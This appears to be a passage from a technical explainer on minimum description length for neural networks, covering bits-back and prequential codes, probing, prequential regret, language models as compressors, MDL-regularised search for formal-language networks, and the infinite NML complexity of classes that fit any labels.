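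*Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) illustrates bits-back coding with a network whose function stays the same when its weight matrix is rotated. The sender wants to convey only the function, so it applies a random rotation, and the receiver recovers the bits that chose it. The rotation therefore adds nothing to the net description length.

### Reading the same quantity from the volume of weight space

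*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the weight term from a neighbourhood of the trained weights. The neighbourhood contains every setting that can be reached by moving away from the trained weights in a straight line before the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a set tolerance. Q is uniform over this neighbourhood, and P is the distribution from which training draws its starting weights.

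If the starting distribution is uniform too, KL(Q, P) is minus log₂ of the neighbourhood's share of the total volume. It is larger when randomly drawn weights are less likely to behave like the trained network. A neighbourhood with a thousandth of the volume takes about 10 bits to state.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate this probability at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight, which is more than storing each weight in 32 bits. This bit count is probably far too high, for two reasons. Trained weights can lie far out in the starting distribution, where codewords are long. The method also tends to underestimate the volume. It draws random directions, searches along each for the distance at which the predictions change too much, and averages these distances raised to the power of the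 number of weights. Almost all the volume lies along a few very long directions that a small sample misses. Scherlis and Belrose report that the plain estimate of the volume is typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by sampling the flatter directions more often, using information that Adam, a common optimiser, already stores.

Comparisons between similar networks are more useful than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version that learned to fit the training images but do badly on a separate set. The poisoned network ended with a smaller volume, and so a longer description, as one would expect from a network that generalises worse. But for much of the training it had the larger volume, and this changed only after about 30,000 steps.

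Scherlis and Belrose's results do not yet fit well with those of Urdshals and colleagues, who study how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. For singular models, the volume should shrink more slowly than the number of weights suggests. Scherlis and Belrose measured about the full rate expected if every weight mattered. They suspect that the cause is their Gaussian starting distribution or their decision to compare predictions instead of training losses.

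A large volume lets a network be described in few bits, but it may not explain why training finds networks that generalise. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings fit all the training images and how well those settings do on test images. Gradient descent's advantage on test images over a typical setting that fits the training data generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. So with very little data, the training method matters a great deal, and volume alone does not explain how well the trained network generalises. The experiments stopped at 600 images and about 150,000 weights, so it is still unclear how these findings apply to large networks.

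### Encoding the labels block by block

The prequential code encodes each label with a model fitted to the earlier ones, so it needs no code for the weights. Retraining a network after every label would take far too long, so in practice the sender and receiver divide the labels into blocks of increasing size and retrain only between blocks.

1. Both parties agree on the architecture, the training procedure, the random seed and the block boundaries.
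2. The sender encodes the first block with the uniform code.
3. Both parties train the network on all the labels sent so far and get identical weights.
4. The sender encodes the next block with this network, and the receiver decodes it.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the labels have arrived.

For MNIST, Blier and Ollivier put the boundaries at 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 32,768 labels. The first eight labels take 26.6 bits, and the last 27,232 are encoded with a network trained on the first 32,768. Training may include dropout (which switches off random parts of the network), early stopping or anything else the receiver can repeat. If early stopping relies on labels, the receiver must already have them. Someone who tries 100 training settings and keeps the one with the shortest code must add log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, to tell the receiver which setting was chosen.

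In 2018, Blier and Ollivier compared this code with the others. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits, with each network's accuracy on test images.

| Code | MNIST | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
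| Two-part, random slice | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures leave out the label bits, so they are lower bounds on the code lengths. In one place, the paper also gives 22.2 thousand bits for the variational code on MNIST, which does not change the comparison. The prequential code needs 0.07 bits per MNIST label and 0.9 per CIFAR-10 label, compared with 3.32 without a model. Large networks can therefore compress their labels despite their many parameters.

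The variational code was almost six times as long as the prequential code on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10, although variational training directly minimises the length of the code. For regular models with few parameters, one would expect the two lengths to differ only by a constant. Blier and Ollivier did not find the cause of the gap. The optimiser may not have found the best Q, independent Gaussians for each weight may approximate the exact posterior too crudely, or the exact mixture code may be long. They doubt that the prior was the cause, because several Gaussian priors gave similar results.

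*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* gives a case where the optimiser was clearly at fault, because a short code existed and gradient descent did not find it. The task was to decide whether a sequence has an odd or an even number of 1s. The short code came from a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with weights constructed by hand. Under a variational code with a flexible prior, these weights took about 870 bits and the training labels took none, and the network also got every longer test sequence right. Training from random weights with the same objective produced weights that took 2.8 million bits and got only 60.4% of the longer sequences right.

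A prequential code has a different weakness, because a large network may predict very badly at first. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but its running total fell below the uniform code's only after 5,000. If the sender can switch models between blocks, they can encode the early blocks with a small network or the uniform code. This saved more than 10,000 bits. Switching only between copies of one network trained for different numbers of passes saved almost as much.

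### Real labels and random labels in a probe

Code lengths can also help show what a network has learned. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a larger network's internal activations. But a probe may learn the task by itself, so high accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the property is present in the activations.

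Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tested this with ELMo, a language model from 2018, on about 950,000 training words labelled with 45 grammatical tags. For comparison, they also used control tags, which they made by assigning each distinct word one random tag wherever it occurs. These tags don't depend on grammar, so a probe can only memorise each word's tag. The table shows code lengths for the real and control tags in thousands of bits.

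| Layer of ELMo | Accuracy, real / control | Variational code, real / control | Prequential code, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single words, no context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random (control) tags than on the real ones, but its code for the control tags is over 60% longer because it includes the bits needed to memorise which tag each word has. At the higher layers, accuracy differs by only 6 to 8 percentage points, while the code for the control tags is more than five times as long. It is still far shorter than the uniform code, which takes more than 5 million bits, because the same word always has the same control tag. Exploiting this regularity takes a large model, though. The variational method removes neurons that it does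 not need, and in the probe for layer 0 it kept 33 and 49 neurons in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the control tags.

Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of them, and code length for none. Their two codes also agree closely, unlike those of Blier and Ollivier, which Voita and Titov suggest may be due to their more modern variational method. The prequential code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe, trained several times on growing parts of the data.

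The same method distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones, a probe on layer 1 still got 95.7% of grammatical tags right, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. But the prequential code for the tags grew from 192,000 bits with the trained network to 294,000 with the random weights.

### How many bits go into the weights

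At the end of a prequential message, the receiver can train on all the labels and has the finished network as well as the data. Blier and Ollivier therefore interpreted the difference between the prequential length and the label bits under the final network as the information that the weights contain about the labels. Yang and colleagues call this difference the prequential regret and ask when it really bounds the length of a description of the weights. (Their comparison is with the final trained network, which need not be the best hypothesis in the class.)

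Their argument imagines training many times with the inputs fixed, while the labels vary as they would in the world. Let T(θ) be the probability that training ends at the weights θ, and T(Y | θ) the probability that the labels were Y given that it ended there. Write p(Y | θ) for the probability that the final network gives the training labels, and q(Y) for the probability that corresponds to the prequential code. The regret is then log₂ p(Y | θ) − log₂ q(Y). Suppose that

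p(Y | θ) ≥ T(Y | θ).

Then we can replace p(Y | θ) by T(Y | θ) and rewrite it with Bayes's rule, where P(Y) is the true probability of the labels:

regret ≥ −log₂ T(θ) + log₂ T(θ | Y) + log₂ (P(Y)/q(Y)).

The first term on the right is the length of a codeword for θ in a code designed for this training procedure. The second is the number of bits that bits-back coding recovers from randomness in training, which is zero if training is deterministic. The third is never negative on average, so the average regret is at least the average net description length of the weights.

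The argument depends on this condition, which fails for the twenty e-mails under the class that uses links. The fit (0.2, 0.8) results from 45 × 45 = 2,025 label patterns, which are all equally probable if the e-mails within each group are alike, so T(Y | θ) is 1/2,025. The fitted model gives the observed labels a lower probability, about 1/22,000. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network, but Yang and colleagues expect it to hold for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, provided many other sets of labels would have led to the same weights. That proviso is doubtful for a large network with a fixed random seed, because changing one label normally changes the weights at least slightly. If the weights identify the labels, T(Y | θ) is 1, and only a network that gives its labels a probability of 1 can meet the condition.

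They also derive a limit on the test error from the regret, but it is too weak to be useful in practice. The proof has to encode how the cases were split into training and test sets, so the limit rules out only outcomes less probable than a random split that puts every error into the test set. A network that is right on every training case and wrong on every test case always satisfies the limit.

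The experiments are better evidence. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay, dropout and seed, and used 40 blocks of increasing size for the prequential code. The regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data. An older estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 when the gap was measured in loss and 0.08 when it was measured in errors. The difference was smaller for Spearman's rank correlation with the gap in loss, which was 0.88 for the regret and 0.85 for the best of the older measures, which came from an earlier paper with the same grid of settings.

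On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation over 99 networks was also above 0.9. Three networks had a negative regret, which is impossible for a description length. These were small networks with very strong weight decay, and they classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly. Their final versions encoded the training labels worse than earlier versions had encoded labels they had not yet trained on. The regret is a useful measure for networks that fit their data, but one should check the training accuracy first.

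Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract n times the final network's average loss on new data from the prequential length, where n is the number of training cases. They call the result excess description length. It measures only what the network has learned that also helps with new cases.

The twenty e-mails show how regret differs from excess description length. With Laplace's rule, the link class takes 17.90 bits prequentially, and the training labels take 14.64 bits under its final predictions (0.25 and 0.75). Twenty new e-mails with the same proportions of spam would also take 14.64 bits, so the regret and the excess description length are both 3.26 bits. The class with a separate probability for each e-mail can memorise the labels. Its prequential code then takes 20 bits, the training labels take 0 bits under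 the final model, and twenty new e-mails take 20 bits. The regret is 20 − 0 = 20 bits, and the excess description length is 20 − 20 = 0 bits.

On average, the excess description length is not negative if no training step increases the expected loss on new data. Donoway and colleagues show that it should be about zero for random labels. This holds as long as the network keeps giving every label equal probability on new cases. A network that memorises random labels often becomes confident on new inputs too, which raises its test loss above the loss from uniform guessing and makes the excess description length negative. Donoway and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that training has damaged the model's predictions.

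The measure is intended to help decide whether further training teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had. If the ability is already there, a few examples should be enough and later ones should add little. If the task has many separate parts, the gain per example can rise until the model has seen all of them. Seeing all of 20 equally common parts takes about 72 random examples on average. Learning the format of the answers can look like learning the task, so the paper recommends scoring only the answer. These predictions come from simplified models of learning, and the tests on real networks are in a companion paper. Since both measures depend on the training procedure, comparing two datasets or two networks makes sense only if the procedure stays the same.

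### Language models as compressors

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Here the text plays the role of the labels, and its code length is the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Practical coding methods come within a few bits of this length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) reports compression rates for such models with and without the size of the weights. On 1 GB of data, the weights of large models take up more space than the models save.

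Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, repeated the comparison with three open Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion weights, and two ordinary compression programs, gzip and zstd. His texts were a sample of 2026 news, a papal encyclical and James Joyce's novel *Finnegans Wake*. The first two appeared about a year after the models' release, so the models are less likely to have trained on them. The table gives his results for the news (1 MB) in bits per byte of text, where uncompressed text takes 8. The last column gives the amount of similar text beyond which each model would compress the text better than zstd, even with the model's weights counted. Greene calculated this amount for the smallest model, and the amounts for the other two models are calculated the same way.

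| Compressor | Without weights | With weights, 8 bits each | Text needed to beat zstd |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 3.03 | |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.47 | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.80 | 4,801 | 2.9 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 32,001 | 18 GB |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 112,001 | 60 GB |

If the weights are not counted, the largest of the three models gives the shortest description of the text. Counting them reverses the ranking, and the largest model would then give a shorter total than the smallest only beyond about 530 GB of text, assuming that further text compresses as well as the sample did. This is the same trade-off between model length and data length as in the choice between classes for the e-mails.

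Researchers disagree about whether a low loss already counts as compression. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) argues that it does, because a model with a lower loss encodes the same text in fewer bits, and the size of the weights becomes negligible once the model compresses enough text. Greene objects that a decoder needs the weights, and that if their size isn't counted, one could hide the whole text inside the program.

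The disagreement is about whether the receiver already has the model. If it does, the loss on new text is a code length, and the weights don't need to be counted. This is usually the case when comparing finished models on text they have not seen. It is not the case for the training text, because the weights depend on that text and the receiver could not have had them beforehand. For that text, the final loss alone leaves out part of the message.

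The prequential code avoids the dispute for training data. Its length is the sum of the losses on successive batches of text, each measured before the model trains on that batch, plus the length of the training program. Greene describes this sum as the area under the loss curve. Only the first pass through the data counts, because after that the receiver already has the text. Two models that end at the same loss can therefore have very different code lengths, and the one that learned faster has the shorter code. The sender and receiver must run exactly the same computation, including rounding errors, or their models will differ and the receiver can no longer decode the text.

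## Training a network with a charge on its weights

Most of the networks in the last section came from ordinary training, which minimises the bits for the labels and ignores the bits for the network. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without the network's bits in the objective, using six small problems for which they already had a correct network. When they minimised the label bits alone, the search replaced the correct network on all six problems with a larger one that fitted the training data better and new data worse.

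### Six languages with known solutions

A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule. In aⁿbⁿ, for example, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability to each possible next symbol, so the next symbol is the label and the symbols before it are the input.

| Language | Example | What the network has to track |
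|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | aaabbb | one count |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | aaabbbccc | two counts |
| Dyck-1 (matched brackets) | (())() | one count |
| Dyck-2 (two kinds of brackets) | [()]() | a stack |
| Arithmetic | ((1+1)+1) | a stack |
| Toy English | dogs think that dogs sleep | nested clauses |

A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first.

Abudy and colleagues generated the strings from grammars with fixed probabilities, so they could calculate the best possible predictions. In aⁿbⁿ, each a is followed by another a with probability 0.7 and by the first b with probability 0.3. Once the b's begin, the rest of the string is certain. A string with n a's therefore takes 1.74 + 0.51(n − 1) bits to encode, or 2.94 on average, and no code has a shorter average.

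For each language they had a "golden" network whose predictions match the grammar. They built two by hand (for arithmetic and toy English), took three from an earlier paper, and found the one for Dyck-1 with a search that minimised description length. Every search began with the golden network among its candidates. If the search drops it, another network must have scored better on the objective, so the failure is not due to the search missing the golden network.

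### Counting the bits of a network

The networks are recurrent, meaning that a unit can receive the value another unit had at the previous step. They can have any number of units and connections. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) gives the code for such a network. The message contains the number of units, then each unit's activation function, bias and outgoing connections. Each connection needs a target, a weight, and one bit to say whether it is recurrent. In the 2021 version, a linear activation function takes no bits, a sigmoid takes 4 and a step function takes 8.

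Each weight is a fraction with a sign. The sign takes one bit. The numerator and denominator are each encoded as a 1 for every binary digit, then a 0, then the digits themselves. For example, 2 becomes 11010 and 5 becomes 1110101, so +2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

In this code, the weight 1 takes 7 bits, 0.1 (1/10) takes 13, and 0.02234 (1117/50,000) takes 57. L1 and L2 penalties, which grow with a weight's absolute value and its square, rank these three weights in the opposite order.

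### What the search did to the correct networks

The search was a genetic algorithm with 500 separate populations ("islands") of 500 networks each. At every step, it drew two networks from an island and replaced the one with the worse score with a randomly changed copy of the other. A change could add or remove a unit or connection, alter a weight, or swap an activation function. Each run used 252 processor cores and ended after 25,000 generations or 48 hours.

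Abudy and colleagues ran the search with four objectives: the label bits alone, the label bits plus an L1 penalty, the label bits plus an L2 penalty, and the label bits plus the network's bits. Networks can grow without limit when there is no penalty, so the researchers capped their size at about three times that of the golden network. This cap favours the objective that uses the label bits alone. The results for aⁿbⁿ are below.

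| Objective | Network bits | Training label bits | Total | Excess bits on test strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (golden network) | 139 | 1,531.8 | 1,670.8 | 0.0% |
| MDL | 139 | 1,529.4 | 1,668.4 | 0.1% |
| L1 | 460 | 1,498.1 | 1,958.1 | 0.2% |
| L2 | 600 | 1,514.7 | 2,114.7 | 11.4% |
| Label bits alone | 430 | 1,488.2 | 1,918.2 | 13.0% |

The test set contained every string up to 1,000 a's beyond the longest training string, weighted by its true probability.

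A wrong network can fit the training strings better than the golden network because a sample never has exactly the frequencies of the grammar. The golden network's 1,531.8 bits imply that the 500 training strings contained 1,789 a's, or 3.58 per string, while the grammar produces 3.33 on average. A network that generates slightly longer strings on average fits this sample better. With enough units, it can also learn which individual lengths came up too often by chance, which is how the search without a penalty saved another 40 bits or so.

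A network can also give probability zero to lengths that don't occur in its training sample. If the longest string in a sample of 500 has 22 a's, a network that never goes past 22 saves about 0.28 bits on the whole sample. But about one new string in 2,560 is longer, and the network has no codeword for it, so its average code length on the language is infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced such zeros with 10⁻¹⁰ to get finite test scores. Otherwise, the test length would have been infinite for five of the six languages when the network was trained on label bits alone, five with L1, all six with L2 and one with MDL.

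The MDL search also fitted the sample slightly. Its 1,529.4 training bits match a probability of 5/7 for another a, instead of 7/10. The 2021 network for this language gives a and b the scores 7/3 and 1 and divides each by their sum. Replacing 7/3 with 5/2 changes the probability of another a from 7/10 to 5/7. The scores 7/3 and 5/2 take the same number of bits to write, so the better fit didn't make the network's description longer. The score that fits best, 1289/500, would have saved another 0.24 label bits but taken 30 more bits to write.

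The next table gives the results for all six languages.

| Language | Golden network, bits | MDL network, bits | Test excess: MDL | L1 | L2 | Label bits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
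| Arithmetic | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

MDL came closest to the optimum every time. Abudy and colleagues conclude that only MDL consistently preserves or compresses the perfect solutions, but this overstates the result for Dyck-2 and toy English. In both, the MDL search replaced a correct network with a much smaller one that predicts about 2% worse, and the smaller network for toy English gives probability zero to some valid sentence. With 500 strings, MDL favors this replacement. For Dyck-2, the smaller network shortens the description by 252 bits and lengthens the encoding of the labels by only 9. Another run found a correct Dyck-2 network of 490 bits. The smaller network loses about 0.05 bits per string compared with a correct one, so the 490-bit network would need more than 3,000 strings to give the shorter message.

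The test for the bracket languages is also weaker than it looks. It covers only strings of up to 10 symbols, while training strings could have up to 200, so it provides little evidence about deep nesting. Each result comes from a single random seed.

In a second experiment, only weights and biases could change, which is closer to ordinary training. The differences between objectives almost disappeared for the two simplest languages, where all of them ended within 0.2% of the optimum. They remained large for toy English, where the excess over the optimum was 0.8% under MDL, 12.7% under L1, 39.3% under L2 and 38.4% with label bits alone.

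The third experiment used gradient descent on three languages, again starting from a correct network. It could not include MDL, because the MDL objective has no usable gradient. Training with each of the other objectives moved the network away from the golden weights. Without a penalty the damage was small (for aⁿbⁿ, the excess rose from 0.1% to 0.2%), but with L1 the excess for Dyck-1 reached 5.0%. Abudy and colleagues tried only one strength for each penalty, so a better-tuned penalty might have done less harm.

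### Searches that started from random networks

In 2021, Lan and colleagues had asked the harder question of whether the search can find correct networks by itself. Each run started with 125,000 random networks without hidden units and trained them on 100 or 500 strings. With the larger samples, the MDL search predicted every predictable symbol correctly for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and two languages that involve doubling or adding. The networks were so small that the researchers could prove they work for strings of any length. The one for aⁿbⁿ counts with a single hidden unit, whose value goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b.

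The best of the standard recurrent networks trained for comparison got 99.8% of the predictable symbols right in aⁿbⁿ. A network that kept predicting b and never ended the string would score about the same, because the test strings had more than 500 b's on average and it would miss only about one symbol in 500.

They also ran the same search on aⁿbⁿ with five objectives. The code lengths are in bits per symbol.

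| Objective | Hidden units | Connections | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network bits alone | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Label bits alone | 126 | 299 | 0.373 | infinite |
| Label bits + L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.376 | 0.553 |
| Label bits + L2 | 6 | 33 | 0.375 | infinite |
| Label bits + network bits | 1 | 7 | 0.381 | 0.258 |

When the objective counts only the bits needed to describe the network, the best network is empty. It gives the three symbols equal probability, so each symbol takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits to encode. Of the four objectives that use the labels, the full MDL objective has the worst training score, but it is the only one that reaches the optimum on the test strings.

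On Dyck-2, the search tried a quarter of a million networks, and the best one it found had a total description of 148,497 bits. The researchers built a correct network by hand that took 147,804 bits, so the objective ranked the two correctly, but the search missed the better one. They suspect that a half-built stack brings no benefit, so no series of small improvements leads to a complete one.

*Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks* (Abudy, Lan and colleagues, 2023), by the same group, applies the principle to a different kind of network, which stores patterns and returns the stored pattern closest to its input. Trained on noisy copies of pictures of digits, an ordinary Hopfield network with enough memory stored the noisy copies. With a charge for each stored pattern, the network usually kept one clean picture per digit, though very noisy pictures led to some extra patterns.

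### Small weights that hold many bits

The penalties did worse than MDL partly because the size of a number is a poor measure of how much information it holds. For example, with 1 for spam, the twenty e-mail labels from the earlier sections can be listed as 0010000100 for the e-mails without a link and 1110111101 for those with one. Written after a binary point, these twenty digits form a single number, about 0.130. A recurrent unit can double this number at each step, and a second unit can read off the digit that moves in front of the point. The network then reproduces all the labels without having learned anything about links.

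The L2 penalty for this weight is 0.017, far less than the penalty of 1 for a weight of 1. In the fraction code, the weight takes 81 bits, compared with 7 for the weight 1 and 20 for the raw labels, so the MDL objective would not select this trick here. Dividing the weight by a thousand and having the network multiply it back in a few steps would make the L2 penalty even smaller.

The opposite also happens, and it may matter more in practice, because a correct network can need large weights. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built an LSTM for aⁿbⁿ by hand. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. Many of the weights are 127, because the gates have to be almost completely open or closed to keep the network from losing a little of the count at every step. Written as a fraction,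 a weight of 127 takes only 19 bits, but it adds 16,129 to the L2 penalty. A typical trained weight such as 0.377 takes 41 bits but adds only 0.14.

They also trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 different settings. The best one handled strings of up to 72 a's and failed at 73, although the longest training string had only 21. It had practically the same label loss as the hand-built network, so the label bits alone could not separate them. The researchers then evaluated the objectives on a grid of weight settings around each network. With the weakest L2 penalty, the lowest value was about 37,200 near the correct network and 42 near the trained one. The description length was 3,920 near the correct network and 5,880 near the trained one. They could search only small neighbourhoods, so a wrong network elsewhere may have an even shorter description.

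Storing labels in the digits of a weight requires unlimited precision. The fractions used in the genetic search allow this, but real hardware does not, and a 32-bit weight can hold at most 32 binary labels. Lan and colleagues also concede that gradient descent would probably never find such weights.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that with fixed precision a small penalty does imply a short description. The proof is for looped networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly. If every nonzero weight has at least a certain size, a small penalty means few nonzero weights. One can describe N of them in roughly N log₂ N bits, because each value takes a constant number of bits and each position about log₂ N. Conversely, Musat shows how to store any program in the positions of the nonzero weights, with nearly the same number of bits per weight.

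For a function whose shortest program has K bits, the smallest possible penalty, in units of the smallest weight, therefore approaches K/log₂ K as K grows. For a million-bit program this is about 50,000. Weight decay of the right strength would then compress almost as well as the best two-part code, but the right strength depends on the complexity of the solution, which is unknown beforehand. The theorem also applies only to the best possible weights, and Musat does not claim that training finds them.

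### Versions that gradient descent can handle

In the fraction code, 1/2 takes 9 bits and 0.501 takes 41, so a tiny change in a weight can make the description much longer. Gradient descent, which trains nearly all large networks, needs an objective that changes smoothly. The genetic search doesn't need gradients, but it took up to 48 hours on 252 cores for networks of a few hundred bits. Abudy and colleagues have not tried it on larger networks or on Transformers.

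The jump from 9 to 41 bits is also partly a result of the chosen code. In the third experiment, gradient descent without a penalty raised the weights of the aⁿbⁿ network from 274 to 5,524 bits but hardly changed its predictions, so most of the new bits must be digits that make no difference. The noisy-weight code of Hinton and van Camp would use few bits for these digits, so the two codes could rank the same networks differently. Code length also depends on the list of activation functions. The Dyck-2 search included a "remainder after division by 3" function because the hand-built stack needs it, and without it a correct network might take many more bits. Abudy, Lan and colleagues noticed the same dependence in their Hopfield networks, where with a plain pixel code there is no reason not to memorise a single training image.

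Wiedemann and colleagues use a code that gives shorter codewords to more common weight values. Counting how often each value occurs is not a smooth operation, so in 2018 they trained with a smooth version of the objective. They replaced each weight with a set of probabilities over the allowed values, then rounded at the end of training. This shrank one image classifier by a factor of 71 with little loss of accuracy. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the smooth objective is an upper bound on the real one.

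*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* uses a charge that encourages weights to gather around a few shared values. As we saw, gradient descent missed the short solution for the odd-or-even task by a wide margin. To find out why, the paper studied a two-layer network that only had to copy its input. During training, the shared distribution collapsed into a single broad peak, while the hand-set solution has several narrow ones. The narrow peaks give the weights a short description, so once they merge, the optimiser can no longer find the short code.

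CompressARC may be the most successful attempt so far. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) applies it to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule and asks the solver to complete another pair. CompressARC trains a new network of 76,000 weights on each puzzle alone. The network turns a random input into probabilities for the colours. Training minimises the bits that specify the input plus the bits that correct the known grids, and the network's output for the missing grid is the answer. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that a single consumer graphics card was enough. Language models had already reached 87.5% on the benchmark, but they were trained on data from the whole internet.

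It is less clear that this counts as a charge on the weights. Liao and Gu's published algorithm has no term for them, although *ARC Prize 2025* says the loss also regularises the network. Even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits, while three example pairs and a test input take about 21,000 bits uncompressed at the largest grid size, 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The charge on the random input may still limit memorisation. An ordinary network trained on each puzzle alone solved only 0.75% of them. But Liao and Gu also designed their architecture to treat rotations, reflections and colour swaps alike, and the comparison does not separate the effect of that design from that of the objective.

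## Choosing when the class can fit any labels

Large networks usually have enough weights to fit any labels, and ordinary training puts little or no penalty on those weights. In the running example, the class with a separate probability for each e-mail can also fit any labels. Maximum likelihood ranks it first, with 0 label bits, while its NML code takes 20 bits, the same as the raw labels. Both numbers would stay the same if we reversed every label or replaced them all with coin tosses. NML does rank the class that uses the links higher, since it takes 18.88 bits. But if every candidate class can fit any labels, as is common with neural networks, neither criterion can rank them.

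### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard image classifiers have this ability. Networks trained on random labels, with the same settings as for the true labels, fitted them perfectly and converged quickly once the fitting started. On CIFAR-10, the error on new images rose with the share of random training labels. It approached 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes, as that share approached 100%.

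The NML complexity of such a network is therefore close to the length of the raw labels, which is 166,096 bits for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Suppose the network could fit only one labelling in a thousand. The sum in the NML formula would still be at least a thousandth of the number of labellings, so its logarithm would be at most 10 bits below the maximum. The NML code could then save no more than 10 bits on any labels, including the real ones. The random-label experiment makes the exact value of the sum unimportant. Nobody can compute it, because that would take the best fit to every possible dataset, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls intractable for most practical models.

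Yet Blier and Ollivier's prequential code, also using a large network, encoded the real CIFAR-10 labels in 45,300 bits. The labels have structure that networks can learn. NML doesn't capture this structure because it treats all settings of the weights alike, while the prequential code is short when a network can predict labels after training on some of the others.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses random labels to argue that the effective class, the hypotheses that training can actually produce, is not simple. If it were, training error and test error would be close. Random labels force the test error up, but the training error is still almost zero. Training generalises well on real labels all the same, so a simple effective class does not explain generalisation. Explicit penalties do not explain it either, since networks can generalise well without them. If description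 length is to explain the choice, the code therefore has to give some hypotheses in the class shorter descriptions than others.

### Why the complexity is infinite for numerical responses

For class labels the complexity is at least finite. Now suppose we want to predict how many minutes someone takes to answer each of n e-mails, using linear regression with d features. With coefficients θ, the observed times y have the probability density

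(2πσ²)^(−n/2) · exp(−|y − Xθ|² / 2σ²)

where X is the table of features, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and |y − Xθ|² is the sum of the squared errors. If there are at least as many features as e-mails, and no row of X is a combination of the others, then for every y some θ satisfies Xθ = y exactly. The squared error is zero, and the density at the best fit is (2πσ²)^(−n/2) whatever the times were. To get the NML distribution, we have to divide this constant by its integral over all possible times, which is infinite.

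A single e-mail is enough to cause what researchers call the infinity problem. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) notes that with one response and σ = 1, any θ that reproduces the response gives it the density 1/√(2π).

The simplest fix is to truncate the data space. If both parties agree that every reply takes between 0 and 20 minutes, and σ is one minute, the integral is finite and the complexity is log₂(20/√(2π)) = 3.0 bits per e-mail. With a range of 40 minutes it is 4.0 bits. The complexity depends on the range and the noise but not on the features, so a model with 200 features has the same complexity as one with two million. Dwivedi and colleagues call the result trivial for this reason. The NML code is the uniform code over the permitted range, as it was over the twenty labels.

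One can also restrict the parameters to a bounded region. This always makes the complexity finite for regular models, but Grünwald and Roos find it unsatisfactory because it is unclear where to put the boundaries.

### Luckiness functions

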